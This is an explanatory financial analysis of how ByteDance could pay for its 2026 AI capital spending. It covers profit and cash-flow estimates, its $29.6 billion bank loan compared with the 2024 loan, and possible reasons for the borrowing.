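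## Can profits pay for the spending, and why did ByteDance borrow?

According to Bloomberg Law, ByteDance would pay for "much of" its 2026 spending from the roughly $50 billion of profit it made in 2025. If it spent $70 billion, that profit would cover 71 per cent and leave $20 billion uncovered. The table repeats the calculation with two lower profit figures, and with spending of $30 billion, the rounded SCMP figure.

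| Net profit | Where the figure comes from | Left after $30 billion of capex | Left after $70 billion of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | First half of 2026, doubled | $10 billion | −$30 billion |
| $42 billion | 2025, from The Information | $12 billion | −$28 billion |
| $50 billion | 2025, from Bloomberg Law | $20 billion | −$20 billion |

In every row, ByteDance's profit covers $30 billion of capex but falls $20 billion to $30 billion short of $70 billion. The dispute over capex matters much more than the dispute over profit, because switching capex figures changes the result by $40 billion, while switching profit figures changes it by $10 billion at most.

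ByteDance had also already spent much of its 2025 profit, so counting all of it toward 2026 servers would count some of the money twice. Adding roughly $5 billion of depreciation back to the $42 billion profit and subtracting about $25 billion of 2025 capex leaves about $22 billion at the end of the year, before any share buybacks. That is less than a third of $70 billion, so most of the money would have to come from cash the business generates in 2026, older savings or lenders.

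### From profit to cash

Nobody has leaked ByteDance's operating cash flow for 2026, but a rough estimate is possible. It starts with a net profit of $40 billion.

The first step is to add depreciation back to profit. No depreciation figure has been published, so it has to be estimated from past purchases. 丁 puts ByteDance's AI capex in 2024 at 80 billion yuan, or about $11 billion. If all equipment lasts five years and ByteDance buys it evenly through each year, depreciation in 2026 would include $2.2 billion from the 2024 purchases, $5 billion from the 2025 purchases, and $3 billion from $30 billion of new purchases. The total of about $10 billion is probably a little low because it leaves out everything bought before 2024.

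If ByteDance bought $70 billion of equipment instead, depreciation would rise by $4 billion to $14 billion, and profit would fall to $36 billion. Operating cash flow would still be $50 billion, ignoring tax, because depreciation is added back to profit.

The $10 billion covers only equipment that ByteDance owns. The estimate doesn't add back the rent that IFRS counts as depreciation, because ByteDance still has to pay it.

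Net profit is already after tax, which leaves only the timing of tax payments to account for. Chinese companies pay income tax in instalments and settle the balance the following spring, so ByteDance would have paid some of its 2025 tax in 2026. Because profit was similar in the two years, the effect should be small, and the estimate omits it.

The problem would be bigger if the $50 billion were a pre-tax figure. Nairametrics (2023), citing the Financial Times, describes earnings before interest and tax as ByteDance's preferred measure of profitability at the time.

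The estimate next subtracts the $6 billion share buyback that ByteDance proposed in November 2026, although the company may pay some of that in 2027. It leaves out the regular buybacks from staff because their total cost is unknown. Arab News' *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over $330 billion as revenue grows* (2025) gives the price in one of them as $200.41 a share, 5.5 per cent more than ByteDance had previously offered. At the valuation in that report, buying back 1 per cent of the company would cost $3.3 billion.

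ByteDance has also begun buying back "Doubao shares", a virtual stock that it grants to staff who work on its AI models. CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026) gives the latest price as $13.08, up from $10 at the previous grant, so buying back 100 million shares would cost about $1.3 billion.

Acquisitions and stakes in other companies would take more cash, but there is no total for those either. ByteDance would gain cash from the sale of its games studio Moonton, which it agreed to in March for just over $6 billion. The estimate assumes the buyer paid in 2026.

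| $ billion, 2026 | With $30 billion of capex | With $70 billion of capex |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit (assumed) | 40 | 36 |
| Depreciation (estimated) | 10 | 14 |
| **Operating cash flow** | 50 | 50 |
| Capex | −30 | −70 |
| **Free cash flow** | 20 | −20 |
| Share buyback (proposed) | −6 | −6 |
| Sale of Moonton (agreed) | 6 | 6 |
| **Left before any borrowing** | 20 | −20 |

The correction improves the result by about $10 billion compared with the simple sum, almost entirely because of depreciation. A profit of $35 billion would lower the result by $5 billion, and a profit of $45 billion would raise it by the same amount. Even if Bloomberg Law's $50 billion were the right profit for 2026, the larger plan would be $10 billion short.

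On these assumptions, ByteDance could spend about $50 billion, or 340 billion yuan, from the cash its business generates that year. That is well above the 200 billion yuan minimum in the SCMP report, so ByteDance could follow that plan without using its savings. Any amount in Bloomberg's reported range, which starts at 400 billion yuan, would require savings or loans.

### The cash ByteDance already had

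The latest leaked cash balance is more than three years old. According to Nairametrics, ByteDance held $51 billion in mid-2023, of which $7 billion was restricted, leaving $44 billion immediately available.

ByteDance has probably added to it since. From mid-2023 to the end of 2025, it earned roughly $90 billion in net profit, counting half of the 2023 total. Its reported capex for 2024 and 2025 was about $36 billion, which leaves about $54 billion. Some of that went to buybacks, acquisitions and equipment outside the AI budget, but nobody outside the company knows how much. If ByteDance kept half of the $54 billion, it would have started 2026 with about $70 billion available.

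That would cover a $20 billion shortfall more than three times over. ByteDance could therefore probably pay for $70 billion of capex in 2026 without a loan, though not from profits alone. But it might not be able to use all of this cash freely, because much of it is presumably in China, and it could not keep covering shortfalls this large for many years.

### What the spending would do to later profits

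Depreciating $70 billion of equipment over five years would add $14 billion a year to ByteDance's costs, and the possible $100 billion of spending in 2027 would add another $20 billion a year. This table shows the depreciation on both years' purchases, counting half a year's depreciation in the year of purchase.

| Depreciation, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion spent in 2026 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
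| $100 billion spent in 2027 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| **Both together** | 7 | 24 | 34 |
| For comparison, $30 billion in each year | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The $34 billion charge for 2028 equals 85 per cent of ByteDance's estimated profit for 2026, and it excludes equipment bought in 2028. A lower tax bill would offset part of the charge, while a shorter working life for the chips would increase it. If the chips lasted four years, the annual charge on the $70 billion alone would be $17.5 billion.

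ByteDance's growth makes this less alarming than it looks. If profit before depreciation, about $50 billion in 2026, grows by 20 per cent a year, it will reach $72 billion in 2028. Subtracting depreciation of $34 billion on the new equipment and $7 billion on what ByteDance bought in 2024 and 2025 leaves a profit of $31 billion. That is still healthy, but lower than in 2025, despite three years of fast growth. Zhang Yiming seems prepared for something like this. 丁 quotes him as saying that the company should be willing to give up some short-term gains for long-term goals.

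If the larger plans are real, cash would fall short of the spending sooner than profit would. With the same growth, operating cash flow would be $60 billion in 2027, $40 billion less than capex. Including the 2026 shortfall of $20 billion, ByteDance would need $60 billion from savings and lenders over the two years.

### How the loan grew from $20 billion to $29.6 billion

Bloomberg reported on 24 June 2026 that ByteDance was in preliminary talks to borrow about $20 billion from banks. Its sources called this a "new-money loan", meaning it would not replace existing debt. The loan could run for three years, with an option to extend to five. The sources said it was unclear what ByteDance would do with the money.

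The company offered the loan to banks in July, with an option to increase the amount. It was a syndicated loan, supplied jointly by a group of banks, and the American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated it. According to 凤凰网, banks that put in at least $1 billion received the most senior title, those that put in at least $500 million received a lesser one, and others could join with less.

Banks had offered more than $30 billion by 19 August, the deadline for commitments. ByteDance had not yet decided whether to borrow more than the original $20 billion. Two weeks later it had settled on $29.6 billion, nearly all of what the banks had offered. 丁 ranks this as the second-largest dollar loan in Asia in 2026, behind a $40 billion bridge loan (a short-term loan until longer-term funding arrives) that the Japanese investment group SoftBank signed in March.

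ByteDance pays a floating interest rate of SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government bonds, plus a margin of 68 basis points (0.68 percentage points). The margin changes if ByteDance extends the loan. On $29.6 billion, the margin comes to about $200 million a year. If SOFR were 3.5 per cent, total interest would be about $1.2 billion a year, or 3 per cent of a $40 billion profit.

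The loan's stated purpose was mainly "general corporate purposes", a standard phrase that lets a borrower spend the money on almost anything. Caixin wrote in *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026) that the loan was to fund ByteDance's AI ambitions. It learned of the deal from a source close to the company, but it isn't clear whether the stated AI purpose came from the source or from Caixin.

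### Did ByteDance sign the loan and draw the money?

The loan was still unsigned when Bloomberg reported it on 3 September. The banks signed the following week, according to *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*, an article in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報 that relays a later Bloomberg report. Twenty-eight banks took part, some through branches or subsidiaries.

Fifteen Chinese banks supplied $18.9 billion, or 64 per cent of the loan. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China lent the most, $3 billion, followed by Bank of China with $2.5 billion. China Construction Bank lent $1.5 billion. 香港商報's *字節跳動傳獲28家銀行逾2300億貸款* (2026) adds that HSBC and two other banks each lent $1.5 billion, the most of any lender from outside China.

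The evidence for the loan is much better than the evidence for either capex figure. Bloomberg followed the loan from first talks to signature, Caixin had its own source for the amount, and later reports break the total down by lender. The loan also involved 28 banks, which makes it hard to keep secret or misremember.

A company can sign a loan before it receives any of the money. Banks commonly give the borrower several months to draw what it needs and charge a small fee on the undrawn amount. 凤凰网 wrote on 15 September that ByteDance had "obtained" about $30 billion, which could equally mean that it had signed an agreement or received the cash. No report says how much ByteDance has drawn, so the loan can't be counted as money spent on AI in 2026.

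### The 2024 loan

ByteDance's previous large loan went through a similar process on a smaller scale. Reuters' *ByteDance taps banks for $9.5 billion Asia dollar corporate loan, sources say* (2024) reported that the company initially sought $9.5 billion. Banks offered more, and The Edge Singapore later reported a final amount of $10.8 billion.

| | 2024 loan | 2026 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount first sought | $9.5 billion | about $20 billion |
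| Final amount | $10.8 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Number of lenders | about 20 | 28 |
| Term | Three years, extendable to five | Three years, extendable to five |
| Opening margin over SOFR | 85 basis points | 68 basis points |
| Coordinating banks | Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan | Citigroup, JPMorgan |
| Reported use | Partly to refinance a $5 billion loan from 2021 | Mainly general corporate purposes |

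The new loan is 2.7 times as large as the old one. (The Next Web says at one point that ByteDance borrowed "half again as much", but that is the increase over the $20 billion target.) If ByteDance used $5 billion of the 2024 loan to pay off the 2021 debt, only $5.8 billion was left for other uses, and the 2026 loan would provide about five times as much new money.

Unless ByteDance extends its $10.8 billion loan from 2024, it has to repay it around 2027, the year for which it was discussing $100 billion of capital spending. If fully drawn, the two loans total about $40 billion, which is less than one year of estimated operating cash flow and helps explain why the banks were comfortable lending.

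### Borrowing because profits fall short

The obvious explanation for the loan is that ByteDance needed it to pay for AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Law's figures from May implied a $20 billion funding gap, and four weeks later ByteDance was asking banks for about that much.

But the match may be a coincidence. It depends on the $50 billion profit figure, which is probably more than ByteDance could spend. ByteDance then increased the loan by almost half because banks offered more, and no one reported a matching increase in its capex plans.

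ByteDance's earlier borrowing also counts against this explanation. In 2024 it made a profit of about $33 billion and spent about $11 billion on AI capex, but still borrowed $10.8 billion from banks. A large loan is therefore not unusual for ByteDance, even when its profit comfortably exceeds its capex.

The proposed buyback also weakens this explanation. A company struggling to pay for its servers would be unlikely to offer shareholders up to $6 billion two months after signing a record loan.

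A shortfall would also require ByteDance to spend far more than the SCMP reported. With capex of $30 billion, the estimate above leaves it with $20 billion to spare. ByteDance would have had great difficulty buying enough chips to spend $70 billion in 2026, so any shortfall was more likely to come in 2027. Borrowing in September 2026 for spending in 2027 would be sensible, but it would be little evidence of the 2026 total.

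### Borrowing because the money is needed outside China

ByteDance could have plenty of cash and still be short of dollars abroad. China restricts how much money companies can move out of the country. A Chinese subsidiary that pays a dividend to a foreign parent must also usually withhold 5 to 10 per cent in tax. On $29.6 billion, that would be $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Borrowing abroad avoids the restrictions and at least postpones the tax.

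ByteDance earns money overseas. 信報's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%* puts the foreign share of first-half revenue at more than 30 per cent, or at least $36 billion. But most of its revenue still comes from Douyin in China, and the overseas business has been spending heavily to grow. None of the leaks breaks down profit by region.

ByteDance's overseas business could run short of cash even under the smaller capex plan. Suppose ByteDance takes in $72 billion abroad in 2026 and keeps a tenth of it, about $7 billion, as profit. If half of its $30 billion of capex goes overseas, the share that Reuters's sources gave for the 2025 plan, it needs $15 billion there. The overseas business would then be $8 billion short, even though the company as a whole had $20 billion to spare.

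ByteDance has expenses in dollars besides capex. It is Microsoft's largest AI customer and was on course to spend over $1 billion a year on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance seeks a record $20bn offshore loan to fund its AI build-out* (2026). It also rents Nvidia chips in Norway and data centres in Malaysia. Foreign investors who sell shares in the proposed buyback will presumably want dollars too.

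Observers saw the previous loan the same way. Feng reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance’s overseas operations to get boost* that the loan was expected to support the company's business abroad, and quoted an analyst who said overseas e-commerce was still in an "input phase".

This explanation's weakness is that it is inferred from ByteDance's circumstances, not from anything the people involved have said. In June, Bloomberg's sources did not know how the company would use the money, and "general corporate purposes" could cover spending in any country. The large share from Chinese banks does not weaken the explanation, because they lend dollars too, often through branches outside mainland China.

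### Borrowing because it was cheap

ByteDance sought its loan at a good time, when banks had money to lend and few large borrowers. Quartz reported in June that syndicated lending in the major currencies in the Asia-Pacific region outside Japan had reached only $61 billion so far that year, a fifth less than in the same period of 2025 and the lowest in 16 years. ByteDance's loan was equal to almost half of that total.

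丁 writes that the resulting interest rate was one of the lowest among similar loans to Chinese technology companies. Cutting the margin from 85 to 68 basis points saves ByteDance about $50 million a year, which hardly matters to a company of its size. The low cost of holding the loan as a reserve matters more. If ByteDance drew the whole loan and deposited it at a rate close to SOFR, it would lose little more than the margin, about $200 million a year plus fees. That is half a per cent of its estimated profit, a modest price for having $29.6 billion available if a large batch of chips came up for sale or TikTok ran into trouble.

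Rich technology companies often borrow in this way. Technology companies worldwide issued $428.3 billion of bonds in 2025 up to the first week of December, according to data cited by Reuters, and American firms issued $341.8 billion of that. Many of these companies could have kept paying for their data centres from cash for a while longer.

The chance to build a reserve cheaply explains why ByteDance took almost all the money the banks offered, but it does not fully explain why the company wanted $20 billion of new money when it had settled for roughly $6 billion two years earlier. ByteDance probably expected to spend much more abroad, in 2027, or both. The need for dollars and the good terms are enough to explain the loan even if ByteDance had no shortage of profit in 2026, so the loan is only weak evidence for the Bloomberg figure.

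### Moonton and other ways to raise money

In March 2026, the Saudi company Savvy Games Group agreed to buy all of Moonton, a Shanghai-based games studio, from ByteDance for more than $6 billion. CnTechPost describes the deal as part of an effort to recoup money from less important businesses while chip prices rose.

The sale price is a fifth of $30 billion, enough to make a visible difference to the smaller plan, but ByteDance would spend it in about a month at the rate of the larger one. ByteDance also has few other businesses of that value that it would be willing to sell. The sale makes at least as much sense as a way to free managers from working on games. ByteDance had already separated its car information business, Dongchedi, in 2023. Dongchedi raised about $600 million from investors the following year, but as an independent company, so ByteDance couldn't spend that money on chips.

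Listed rivals can sell new shares. Alibaba raised about HK$80 billion ($10 billion) this way in August 2026, and 丁 reports that all the proceeds were for AI, with about 60 per cent going to computing infrastructure around the world. ByteDance is not listed. It could sell new shares privately, but it has instead been buying shares back and asking investors to wait until 2030 for a listing.

ByteDance could also sell bonds. Tencent raised the equivalent of about $4.7 billion that way in June, partly to refinance old debt and partly for general purposes that included AI. There are no reports of a similar plan at ByteDance. Bond investors normally expect to see a company's accounts before they buy, and a document sent to hundreds of funds would soon reach the press. Banks can examine the accounts in confidence, which may be enough for a company as private as ByteDance to prefer bank loans.
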